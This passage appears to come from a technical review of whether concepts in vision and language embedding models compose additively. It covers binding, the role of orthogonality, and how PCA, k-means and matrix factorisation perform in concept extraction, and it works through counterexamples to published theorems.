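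If embeddings were exactly additive, unseen combinations would be easy to predict. For example, the embedding of a red sphere would equal red cube + blue sphere − blue cube. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are additive and the concept vectors are otherwise linearly independent, two combinations per concept are enough to classify all the rest. They tested this on four pretrained models. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy for some attribute, but no model did so for every attribute. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. Additivity therefore seems to vary a lot between attributes, which an overall R² doesn't show.

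The geometry of the space may explain some of the shortfall. Researchers usually scale CLIP embeddings to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere generally lies off it. To address this, Berasi, Farina and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a flat space that touches the sphere in *Not Only Text* (2025). Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh report in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) that Berasi and colleagues found CLIP's image embeddings to be approximately additive after this projection, as Trager and colleagues had found for text.

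### The same concept in different settings

Sonthalia and colleagues studied whether a concept keeps the same direction across different kinds of images. They tested ten concept changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. Two and three appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired every image of "two" with a similar image of "three" and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then calculated the cosine between each difference and the average difference, either from the same kind of image or from another kind. This condition is weaker than additivity, because the differences need to share a direction but not a length.

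Across 46 image models, the cosines exceeded a random baseline in 99.1% of tests within a setting and 52.2% of tests between settings. The within-setting test is not very demanding, because if the average "two" and the average "three" differ at all, the differences will tend to point from one average to the other.

The results behind the second figure vary widely. The change from dog to horse carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, but the change from dry to wet carried over between subjects in only 18.3%. Even where Sonthalia and colleagues detected a shared direction, it was often weak. For two and three in CLIP, every comparison between settings passed the test, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting.

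A model may therefore have no single vector for "dirty". If it represents dirty kitchens and dirty pools along different directions, two separate vectors match the model better than one general "dirty" vector, even though a person would prefer the general one. Fortunately for concept extraction, models whose directions were more consistent within settings also tended to have more consistent directions across settings.

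### Two objects in one scene

With two objects, addition runs into a problem that no choice of concept vectors can solve. If an embedding were the plain sum of the vectors for everything in the scene, a red cube with a blue sphere would be

red + cube + blue + sphere

and so would a blue cube with a red sphere. Telling these scenes apart requires binding, which means representing which concepts belong to the same object.

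Lewis, Nayak and colleagues raised the question for CLIP in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022). According to Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), it is one of several studies in which CLIP failed to match scenes with the right descriptions. Stein and colleagues based their CLEVR setup on Lewis and colleagues' but used only single objects.

Yet a classifier trained only on CLIP's image embeddings, or only on its caption embeddings, can tell which colour goes with which shape. To find out how the embeddings encode this, Uselis and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing a given object, such as a red cube, and did the same for each single concept. They then rebuilt the embeddings of two-object scenes by adding up either the object vectors or the concept vectors. The table gives R² for computer-generated images and for captions.

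| Scenes rebuilt from | CLIP, images | Untrained, images | CLIP, captions | Untrained, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Objects, separate vectors by position | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Concepts | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Concepts, separate vectors by position | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Uselis and colleagues conclude that concepts explain most of the variation between scenes. For images, this is true only if "red" can have one vector for the first object and another for the second. With a single vector for "red", which is what people usually want from concept extraction, R² falls from 0.71 to 0.30. Using a separate vector for each position also weakens the argument that sums can't show which colour belongs to which object, because swapping the colours then changes the sum.

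Object vectors fit better than concept vectors because they contain information that concept vectors lack. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's image embeddings and trained new classifiers on the remainder, accuracy on concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.05, but accuracy on objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors removed both kinds of information. CLIP's embedding of a red cube therefore has a component specific to red cubes, so a conjunction vector for "red cube" isn't necessarily an extraction error. But CLIP may not have learned this component, because accuracy on objects also fell only slightly in the untrained network, from 0.71 to 0.66.

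The extra component doesn't seem to follow a reusable rule, so the part of the embedding that generalises is largely the additive part. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict scene embeddings from a list of the objects' concepts and tested them on scenes made entirely of new objects. Once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects, classifiers applied to the predictions recognised the concepts with over 80% accuracy. But for image embeddings, the classifiers never recognised more than 20% of the objects.

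This limit doesn't apply to all embedding models. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-like models from scratch on symbolic scenes, and with enough different objects in training, the models recognised new objects almost perfectly. The formula that best described their embeddings added a product of concept vectors to the sum. Unlike a sum, a product can bind attributes that belong to the same object. If "red" is 2, "blue" is 3, "cube" is 4 and "sphere" is 5, both scenes above sum to 14, but multiplying within each object and then adding gives 8 + 15 = 23 for the first and 12 + 10 = 22 for the second. When the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it captured the concepts but almost none of the objects.

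Binding errors also occur in models that answer questions about images. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three such models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Two combinations with the same colour or the same shape were always more similar than two with neither in common, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. We would see this pattern if each combination's vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, but also if the sum included an extra part specific to that combination. We therefore can't tell from the pattern how large any extra part is.

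Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether an image of 2 to 40 coloured shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. The models were less accurate when the most similar distractor's vector was closer to the target's. They missed purple hearts, and they also reported them when the image contained only a purple star and a blue heart. The correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.69 to −0.97, but they were calculated from averages over groups of trials, which usually give stronger correlations than individual trials do.

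The same experiments offer some support for using averages as reference vectors. Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's vector with another's inside three models while the models processed real photographs. The models output the new colour in 85 to 96% of attempts when the vectors were made by averaging. When the vectors were directions taken from trained classifiers, the rate was 3.7% for two of the models and 61% for the third.

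### Language models

There is less evidence on text, and it is harder to interpret. For the factual statements, the nearest equivalent to the coloured shapes, the labelled averages were again roughly orthogonal between attributes but predicted composites only somewhat better than random vectors did. In the other main result, Guo and colleagues' test on left-out combinations, correct labels did better than shuffled ones. Both results point to some additive structure, but unlike R², neither measures how much of an embedding that structure accounts for.

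The caption results above come closer, with an R² of 0.83 from concepts alone. But CLIP's text encoder is small, and these captions do little more than list the objects and their concepts. Embeddings of ordinary prose are probably less additive.

Language models also keep a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), which lets them bind concepts in a way that a single embedding can't. Uselis and colleagues cite earlier work that found "binding IDs" in these vectors. These IDs link tokens that belong together. A concept extraction method that uses only one vector per text may miss this mechanism.

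### How much there is to find

Embeddings of single objects with simple visual attributes have enough additive structure for an extraction method to find. On CLEVR, the labelled averages predict the composites almost perfectly, so if a method's vectors fail to compose there, the problem is probably the method. On the factual statements, even the labelled averages do poorly, so a low score may be due to the embeddings rather than the method.

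On larger sets of attributes, embeddings are only partly additive, and a good extraction method should find that some attributes compose much better than others. Scenes with several objects are harder still, as are abstract properties such as wetness. In these cases, a perfectly compositional set of vectors may not be faithful to the model.

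## Is orthogonality between attributes enough for concepts to compose?

Without labels, an extraction method can't average the red images, so it can't check directly whether its vectors for "red" and "sphere" compose by addition. It must instead impose a property on the vectors. Stein and colleagues propose the pattern they saw among the labelled means, where vectors from different attributes are orthogonal and vectors from the same attribute are not. PCA doesn't fit this pattern because it makes all its vectors orthogonal, even those for "red" and "blue". K-means, NMF and dictionary learning don't enforce orthogonality at all.

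Stein and colleagues say that the pattern is necessary and sufficient for concepts to compose, but neither claim follows from their proofs. Uselis and colleagues later proved a stronger result, in which orthogonality and additivity are separate conditions that both matter.

### Averages of random vectors

The main theorem of Stein and colleagues concerns two attributes, one with l concepts and the other with l′. It assumes that each composite concept, such as "red sphere", has a random vector whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The vector for "red" is then the average of the vectors for "red sphere", "red cube" and "red cylinder", minus the average of all the composite vectors.

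The theorem shows that when the vectors have many entries, there is a high probability that every vector from one attribute is nearly orthogonal to every vector from the other, and that each attribute contains at least two vectors that are not orthogonal to each other.

The conclusion about vectors within an attribute follows from centring alone, because the centred vectors for the colours sum to zero. For vectors from different attributes, the proof uses the fact that long random vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal to one another. In the dot product of "red" and "sphere", the terms that pair two different composites therefore almost vanish, and only squared lengths remain. With d entries per vector, these cancel:

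"red" · "sphere" ≈ (d / ll′)(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0

The theorem assumes that the composites are independent random vectors, so "red sphere" has no more in common with "red cube" than with "blue cube". Additivity would require that changing a sphere to a cube moves red and blue objects by the same vector, but under this assumption the two shifts differ. The theorem therefore shows that averaging and centring produce the orthogonality pattern even in data with no additive structure, so finding the pattern among the labelled means does not prove that they compose.

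### How much of a random grid is additive?

Two-way analysis of variance can measure how far such a grid is from additive. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not in the paper. Carnegie Mellon University's *Two-Way ANOVA* explains that in an additive model, the effect of changing one factor doesn't depend on the level of the other. Variation that breaks this rule is called interaction.

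With one vector per composite, the grid has ll′ − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent ways the vectors can differ from their average. By the formula in McMaster University's *Degrees of Freedom For a Factorial ANOVA*, l − 1 of these belong to the first attribute, l′ − 1 to the second and (l − 1)(l′ − 1) to the interaction. Random vectors vary equally in all of these ways on average, so the additive parts explain this share of the variance:

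(l − 1 + l′ − 1) / (ll′ − 1)

The table's last column gives the typical cosine between a centred composite and each of its two concepts, for example between "red sphere" and "red".

| Grid | Additive share of variance | Cosine with own concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 67% | 0.58 |
| 3 by 3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 by 5 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 10 by 10 | 18% | 0.30 |
| 80 by 80 | 2% | 0.11 |

Small grids look fairly additive by chance because a few averages can fit a few vectors quite well. On a 3 by 3 grid like the coloured shapes, half the variance is additive even if the composites are pure noise. On the far larger grids that Uselis and colleagues used, that share would be well under 1%, so chance doesn't plausibly explain their R² of 0.4 to 0.6.

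The table also shows the error in a corollary that Stein and colleagues draw from their theorem, which is that a weighted sum of "red" and "sphere" approximately rebuilds "red sphere". In their proof, "red sphere" has a non-zero cosine with each of these two vectors and a near-zero cosine with the other concepts, and they infer that the two vectors are enough. But a vector can overlap with two others and still point mostly elsewhere. In the 3 by 3 case, cosines of 0.5 with two orthogonal vectors account for 0.5² + 0.5², or half, of the squared length, and no choice of weights recovers the other half. The near-zero cosines are also wrong for small grids, because the proof neglects the average of all the composites. Including it gives "red sphere" a cosine of about −0.25 with "blue".

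A random grid can even pass the test of predicting composites from concept scores. Suppose the images of each composite form a tight cluster, and the nine clusters lie in random places. The typical scores are:

| Object | "Red" | "Sphere" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Other red objects | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other spheres | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All others | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

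Adding the scores ranks the red spheres first, and the same works for the other eight composites, so mean average precision would be perfect. The perfect value for the labelled means on CLEVR is therefore weaker evidence of additivity than it appears.

The test is partly circular, because red spheres contribute to the averages for both "red" and "sphere". If we leave red spheres out of the averages, the expected dot product between each average and the red spheres falls to zero. This is a strong reason to test on left-out combinations, as Guo and colleagues did.

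Conversely, concepts can compose perfectly without showing the pattern. In the earlier example with four points, colour and shape are exactly additive and orthogonal. But if red cubes and blue spheres are three times as common as the other two combinations, the labelled means for "red" and "cube" have a cosine of 0.86. Natural photographs rarely show every combination equally often, so a high cosine between two labelled means may only reflect which concepts often occur together.

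### Orthogonality in high dimensions

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) took an account that represents concepts as directions and extended it to categories such as "animal". They predicted that the vector for a broad category would be orthogonal to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category, such as "mammal". They reported that Gemma-2B fits this prediction.

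*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the code on categories where the result should have failed. Emotions showed the same orthogonality, with "joy" nearly orthogonal to "sadness" instead of opposite to it. So did nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and the orthogonality also appeared when random vectors replaced the model's trained word vectors.

Part of the explanation is that Park and colleagues first whiten the vectors, which pushes the vectors for different words towards right angles. Stein and colleagues only centre the labelled means before comparing them, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. The other part, that random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, does apply. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.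 *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports simulations in which a model with enough dimensions tended to learn nearly orthogonal vectors even for concepts that depended on each other.

Still, the untrained image network that Uselis and colleagues tested had much larger cosines between attributes than the trained models did. Small cosines in a trained model can therefore reflect training, but they don't show that the vectors add.

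### Orthogonal vectors whose sum fails

Stein and colleagues have another theorem that doesn't assume random vectors. Its concept vectors have length 1, and every vector from one attribute is exactly orthogonal to every vector from the other. Each vector also separates its concept perfectly, so any image with the concept scores higher than any image without it. According to the theorem, the sum of two such vectors, v and v′, then separates the composite concept perfectly. If this were true, orthogonality and good individual vectors would be enough to find small white birds by adding "white" to "small".

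Because v and v′ are orthogonal and have length 1, the composite's score is the sum of their scores divided by √2. The proof compares an image that shows both concepts with one that doesn't show both, and assumes that the first scores higher on each vector. This holds if the second image has neither concept, but it can fail if that image has one of them. For example, a red cube can score higher on "red" than a red sphere does.

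Four embeddings of length 1 in three dimensions are enough for a counterexample. Let "red" and "sphere" be the first two axes, and let "blue" and "cube" be their opposites. Each embedding's first two entries are its concept scores for "red" and "sphere", and its third entry makes the length 1.

| Object | "Red" | "Sphere" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Red cube | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
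| Blue sphere | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Blue cube | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All the theorem's assumptions hold. Both red objects score at least 0.5 on "red" and both blue ones at most 0.2, and the same is true of spheres and cubes on "sphere". But the sum ranks the red cube and the blue sphere above the red sphere. (Dividing by √2 doesn't change the order.)

Weighting the scores can't fix this. If we plot each object's pair of scores, the red sphere lies inside the triangle formed by the other three objects, and a weighted sum is always highest at a corner of the triangle. The linear model used for mean average precision would therefore also fail to rank the red sphere first, even though every concept has a perfect ROC-AUC.

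The theorem holds if we also assume that each concept's gap is larger than the other concept's spread. A concept's gap is the lowest score among images that have it minus the highest score among images that don't. Its spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among images that have it. Under this assumption, the sum of the two scores always ranks red spheres first. For example, a red sphere can score lower than a red cube on "red" by at most the spread of "red", but it scores higher on "sphere" by at least the gap of "sphere". The earlier example doesn't meet the assumption, because both gaps are 0.3 and both spreads are 0.4.

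A concept vector needs to give similar scores to all images that show the concept. Orthogonality to other concept vectors doesn't ensure this, because the embeddings themselves can still make the score for "red" depend on shape.

### What generalisation requires

Uselis and colleagues approach the problem from the other end in the theoretical half of their 2026 paper on vision embedding models. They suppose that classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts also work on the rest, and ask what the embeddings must then look like. In their setting there are k attributes, each combination of concepts has a single embedding, and a linear classifier predicts each attribute. Uselis and colleagues impose three conditions:

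- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of embedding space that the classifiers would label as that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the real work is done by the other two conditions.

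The main proposition covers k attributes with two concepts each and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It applies to either of two kinds of training set. The first is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, or 513 of the 1,024 possible with ten attributes. The second is any one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single attribute, or 11 combinations with ten attributes. If the three conditions hold for every set of either kind, the embeddings must be exact sums of one vector per attribute, and changing one attribute must move them at right angles to changing another.

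The proof is easiest to follow for the smaller sets. It relies on an earlier result that gradient descent on this loss approaches the classifier with the widest margin, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If a set has one red combination and k blue ones, the red one is the only example on its side, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Each combination is the only one of its colour in some permitted set, and by stability all the sets give the same classifier. Every combination therefore lies on the edge of the margin. This means that all red objects get the same score for colour regardless of their other attributes, so the spread described above is zero.

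The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two groups. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two combinations that differ only in colour. Changing blue to red therefore always moves the embedding by the same vector, which is what additivity means. Changing the shape can't affect the colour score, so it must move the embedding parallel to the colour boundary, at right angles to the shift in colour.

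They also prove the converse, that if the embeddings are additive and the attributes are orthogonal, classifiers trained on any permitted set are identical and correct on every combination. The shortest line between the red and blue groups then joins two combinations that differ only in colour, because by Pythagoras' theorem any additional difference makes the line longer. Every permitted set contains such a pair for each attribute, so every permitted set gives the same boundary.

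### Additive but not orthogonal

Two small examples, worked out here with the same widest-margin classifiers, show why generalisation needs both properties. With two attributes, the permitted training sets are all the sets of three combinations. Suppose "red" is (1, 0), "cube" is (0.6, 0.8), and "blue" and "sphere" are their opposites. The embeddings are the plain sums:

| Object | Embedding |
|---|---|
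| Red cube | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Red sphere | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Blue cube | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Blue sphere | (−1.6, −0.8) |

These concepts are compositional by Stein and colleagues' definition, and each vector separates its concept perfectly. The cosine between the "red" and "cube" vectors is 0.6, so orthogonality isn't necessary for composition in that sense.

But whether a colour classifier generalises depends on which combination its training set leaves out. If the blue cube is missing, the widest-margin boundary runs halfway between the two spheres, where the first entry is −0.6. The blue cube has a first entry of −0.4, so the classifier labels it red. If the blue sphere is missing instead, the boundary tilts and the classifier gets all four objects right.

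Orthogonality without additivity is also not enough for concepts to compose. In one example, the red and blue cubes are at (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the red and blue spheres are at (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The labelled means for colour and shape are orthogonal, but changing the colour moves a cube twice as far as a sphere. A colour classifier trained without the blue sphere places that sphere exactly on the boundary between red and blue.

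Additivity is enough for adding two concept vectors and recovering their composite. If a classifier has to learn concepts from a few combinations and apply them to other combinations, orthogonality helps as well. An extraction method can always make its own vectors orthogonal, but that doesn't make the model's embeddings additive.

### How many dimensions are necessary?

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers can recognise every combination only if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes, d ≥ k, regardless of the number of concepts per attribute. For example, three attributes with two concepts each have eight combinations, but in a plane the classifiers' boundaries are three lines, which create at most seven regions. In general, k boundaries produce fewer than 2^k regions when d is less than k. The bound can be reached by giving each attribute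 one axis and placing its concepts at different points along that axis.

This is a minimum for reading the concepts, and the scores may still vary a lot among images that share a concept. Uselis and colleagues also consider an ideal "on-off" case, in which a classifier gives one fixed score when its concept is present and a lower fixed score when it is absent. With k attributes of n concepts each, this takes at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For three colours and three shapes, the minimum rises from two to five. For 100 attributes of ten concepts each, it rises from 100 to 901, which is more dimensions than many CLIP models have. Because on-off scores don't vary among images that share a concept, adding them would always rank the right composite first. A model with many more concepts than dimensions can't produce such scores for all of them.

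In experiments with synthetic data, networks trained from scratch tended to learn additive, orthogonal representations, especially when there were many attributes. Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to the minimum of k dimensions, while those that treated each concept as a separate yes-or-no question typically used about 2k.

### How realistic is stability?

Stability is the most demanding of the three conditions, because two classifiers trained on different images almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Uselis and colleagues call the condition an idealisation and leave open whether approximate stability would imply approximate additivity.

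Without stability, the conclusion fails even if linear classifiers can read every concept perfectly. Uselis and colleagues construct two-dimensional embeddings in which linear classifiers recognise every combination of two attributes, but the embeddings can't be written as sums of one vector per attribute. The classifiers' boundaries can lie so close together that some concepts occupy only thin regions of the space. Adding more concepts doesn't remove the problem.

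The theory makes other simplifications. It keeps the embedding model fixed and retrains only the classifiers, whereas developers train a model like CLIP once, on one dataset. It gives each combination a single embedding, although real photographs of small white birds differ in many other ways. The main proof covers only attributes with two concepts, so it doesn't strictly apply to three colours and three shapes. When Uselis and colleagues test real models, they assume the result extends naturally to more concepts.

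Limiting the lengths of vectors can also force near-orthogonality. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature in the embedding from the probe that a classifier uses to read it. The paper proves that different features can have almost parallel vectors and still be readable. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995. The probes (1, −10) and (0, 10) recover the two features without interference, but they have to be about ten times as long as the vectors. The paper also proves that if feature vectors and probes must both have lengths near 1, different features need approximately orthogonal directions.

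This condition may be more realistic than exact stability, because long probes amplify any noise in the embedding. But it concerns how well features can be read from an embedding, and doesn't establish that real embeddings are sums of feature vectors.

### Attributes that vary independently

Another possible source of orthogonality is the structure of the training data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied small language models trained on sequences generated jointly by five hidden processes. Each symbol in a sequence combined the outputs of all five processes at that step, so nothing in the data labelled the parts. To predict the next symbol, a model has to track what the sequence so far reveals about each process.

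The model can store one joint description of all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate descriptions in orthogonal subspaces, which take only 10 dimensions in total. Shai and colleagues prove that separate storage loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the sequence so far is known, learning more about one process gives no information about the others. Otherwise, separate storage discards the correlations between them.

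In the independent case, about 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variation in the model's internal states, compared with the 135 that joint storage would need. Larger models, which had enough room for the joint description, gave similar results. When the researchers added dependencies that made separate storage lossy, the models still began with separate storage and only gradually added dimensions to capture the correlations.

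Even the larger models were small and trained on artificial sequences, so the result may not carry over to CLIP. But it suggests that orthogonal, additive concepts are more likely when attributes vary independently, as colour and shape do in CLEVR, than when they are correlated. A bird's colour and size, for example, both depend on its species. A model that has learned such correlations may store information about particular combinations, which no sum of separate concept vectors would capture.

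## Do clustering, PCA and matrix factorisation find concepts that compose?

None of the common methods explicitly searches for attributes, so whether their vectors compose by addition depends on their objectives. The earlier four-point example is a good test because its embeddings are exactly additive, so any failure must come from the method. The red cube is at (2, 1), the red sphere at (2, −1), the blue cube at (−2, 1) and the blue sphere at (−2, −1). An ideal method would return (2, 0) for "red", (−2, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "cube" and (0, −1) for "sphere".

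### K-means on the four points

With four clusters, k-means returns the four objects themselves, which are conjunction vectors. Each centre sits exactly on a point, so the error is zero. The four ideal vectors would do worse on the k-means objective, with a total squared error of 4, because the nearest one to each object is its colour, one unit away.

K-means can't recover both the colours and the shapes with any number of clusters, because it assigns each object to only one cluster. With two clusters, it separates red from blue but not cubes from spheres, because the colours are further apart than the shapes. With three, it returns one colour and two combinations, such as "red", "blue cube" and "blue sphere".

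Adding conjunction vectors gives what they have in common. For example, "red cube" plus "red sphere" is (4, 0), which points towards "red". But if someone takes the "red sphere" vector to mean "red" and the "blue cube" vector to mean "cube", their sum should point towards the red cube. Instead it is (0, 0), which has no direction.

### PCA on two colours and on three

On the four points, PCA finds concepts that compose. Its first component runs along the colour axis and its second along the shape axis. Each component has one concept at each end, so adding the components or their negatives gives all four combinations of colour and shape.

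This depends on colour and shape varying by different amounts. If the four points formed a square, every pair of perpendicular axes would fit equally well, including a pair with one axis running from the red cube to the blue sphere. Correlations between attributes matter too, but less. If red cubes and blue spheres are three times as common as the other objects, PCA's axes tilt by about 17 degrees. The labelled mean for "cube", which is the usual reference vector, tilts by 45 degrees in the same data, so PCA is closer to the true shape direction.

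PCA has more difficulty with three colours. After centring, the vectors for three equally distinct colours lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, which PCA describes with two perpendicular axes. Each axis can give its highest score to only one colour, so one of the three has no axis of its own. That colour lies towards the negative end of an axis, so a linear model can still find it using negative weights, but Stein and colleagues' definition of composition allows only positive weights.

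Three colours and three shapes together vary in only four dimensions. PCA should therefore find four useful components for six concepts, leaving one colour and one shape without a vector.

### Matrix factorisation on the four points

Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) can rebuild the four points exactly from the ideal vectors. It can also rebuild them exactly from the four objects, or from the tilted vectors (1, −1.5) and (0.4, 1) and their opposites, although the tilted vectors rebuild the red sphere from "red" and "cube". Any three vectors that surround the origin also work, such as (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (2, −2), which match none of the concepts or combinations. The error is zero in every case, so minimising it does not favour the additive solution.

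In practice, the solution SemiNMF reaches depends on its starting point. The standard algorithm starts from a k-means solution, which with four vectors already has zero error, so the algorithm stays at the four combinations.

Ordinary NMF, which also forbids negative numbers in the vectors, can do better. Adding (2, 1) to every point makes the data non-negative and puts the blue sphere at (0, 0). Apart from their lengths, the only two vectors that then fit exactly are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are "red" and "cube", with blue represented by the absence of red and sphere by the absence of cube. But the result depends on the shift. If we add (3, 2) instead, infinitely many pairs of vectors fit exactly. CLIP embeddings contain negative numbers, so they would need a similar shift before NMF could be applied.

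Dictionary learning also penalises using many vectors at once, which favours vectors that represent combinations of concepts, because each object then needs one vector instead of two.

DebugML's *compositional concepts* attributes these methods' failures to the mismatch in orthogonality described earlier. That explanation fits PCA, but the more basic problem with k-means is that it assigns each object to only one cluster, and making the cluster centres orthogonal wouldn't change that.

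### The 2024 comparison

Stein and colleagues tested these methods, along with Concept Transformer and a set of random vectors, on the controlled versions of CLEVR, the bird photographs and the factual statements. They used the measures described earlier.

"Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning" lists the number of vectors only for CCE, which extracts nine on CLEVR. If k-means also had nine, it had exactly enough for one per combination of colour and shape.

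| Measure and dataset | PCA | K-means (ACE) | Dictionary learning | SemiNMF | Concept Transformer | Random | Labelled means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, CLEVR | 0.981 | 0.834 | 0.891 | 0.780 | 0.575 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| Precision, birds | 0.663 | 0.651 | 0.650 | 0.629 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 0.808 |
| Precision, statements | 0.467 | 0.551 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.428 | 0.461 | 0.625 |
| Compositionality score, CLEVR | 3.684 | 3.474 | 3.367 | 3.716 | 4.929 | 4.925 | 3.162 |
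| Compositionality score, birds | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.462 |
| Compositionality score, statements | 3.975 | 3.727 | 3.708 | 3.781 | 4.348 | 4.348 | 3.743 |
| Cosine to labelled means, CLEVR | 0.580 | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 1 |
| Cosine to labelled means, birds | 0.503 | 0.719 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Cosine to labelled means, statements | 0.459 | 0.648 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 1 |

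Precision here is mean average precision for composites, and lower compositionality scores are better.

Concept Transformer's vectors are indistinguishable from random vectors on most of these measures. Its training does not tie these vectors to directions in the embedding space, so this result is weak evidence about whether it learned useful concepts.

Stein and colleagues conclude that all the existing methods are significantly less compositional than the labelled means. PCA's precision on CLEVR, 0.981, is a clear exception. The paper reports the labelled means' precision as 1.000 in its table and 0.971 in its text.

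The next table puts the compositionality scores on a common scale by showing how much of the gap between random vectors and labelled means each method closes. It does the same for precision. Random vectors are a natural zero for the compositionality score because, in hundreds of dimensions, they are nearly orthogonal to every embedding and can reconstruct almost none of it.

| Share of gap closed | PCA | K-means | Dictionary learning | SemiNMF |
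|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality score, CLEVR | 70% | 82% | 88% | 69% |
| Compositionality score, birds | 88% | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| Compositionality score, statements | 62% | 103% | 106% | 94% |
| Precision, CLEVR | 96% | 62% | 75% | 49% |
| Precision, birds | 60% | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Precision, statements | 4% | 55% | 44% | 39% |

The methods fall short by varying amounts, and none is best throughout. PCA closes nearly the whole gap in precision on CLEVR and almost none of it on the statements. These shares of the precision gap are approximate because the random vectors' precision varied by 0.03 to 0.09 between runs.

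### Evidence that the methods found combinations

CLEVR is the most informative of the three datasets because the labelled means do almost perfectly on it. The appendix of the published paper gives a ROC-AUC for every colour, shape and combination, and Stein and colleagues give the cosines for each in an undated draft of the paper. The table averages the ROC-AUCs and cosines within each group.

| Method | AUC, colours | AUC, shapes | AUC, combinations | Cosine, colours | Cosine, shapes | Cosine, combinations |
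|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| SemiNMF | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| PCA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

K-means, dictionary learning and SemiNMF separate the shapes and the combinations almost perfectly but do much worse on colours. This seems odd at first, because a method that can pick out red cubes, red spheres and red cylinders should also be able to pick out red things in general.

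Conjunction vectors explain the pattern. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a method returns one vector for each of the nine colour-shape combinations, the embeddings are additive, and shape changes an embedding more than colour does. The "red sphere" vector ranks red spheres first, other spheres second, other red objects third and everything else last. All spheres outrank all other objects, so the vector's ROC-AUC for "sphere" is 1. For "red", a third of the red objects are spheres and outrank everything that isn't red. The rest outrank only four of the six non-red combinations, because green and blue spheres rank above them. The ROC-AUC for "red" is therefore 1/3 + (2/3)(4/6), or 0.78, within the observed range of 0.76 to 0.82.

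All three methods' vectors also have higher cosines with the combinations than with the colours or the shapes. For k-means, seven of the nine combinations have a cosine of at least 0.95 with some vector. The exceptions are red cylinders (0.83) and green cylinders (0.84), which k-means probably put in one cluster. Their ROC-AUCs, 0.94 and 0.92, are the lowest of the nine for k-means, and are close to the 0.94 that each would get from a vector that ranked the two kinds equally and above everything else.

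Precision suffers because a linear model can't single out the red cube. If we use the "red sphere" vector for "red" and the "blue cube" vector for "cube", and add their scores, the red cube ties with the red sphere, the blue sphere and the blue cube. The sum only separates objects that are neither green nor cylinders from the rest. Other weights rank either the red sphere or the blue cube above the red cube.

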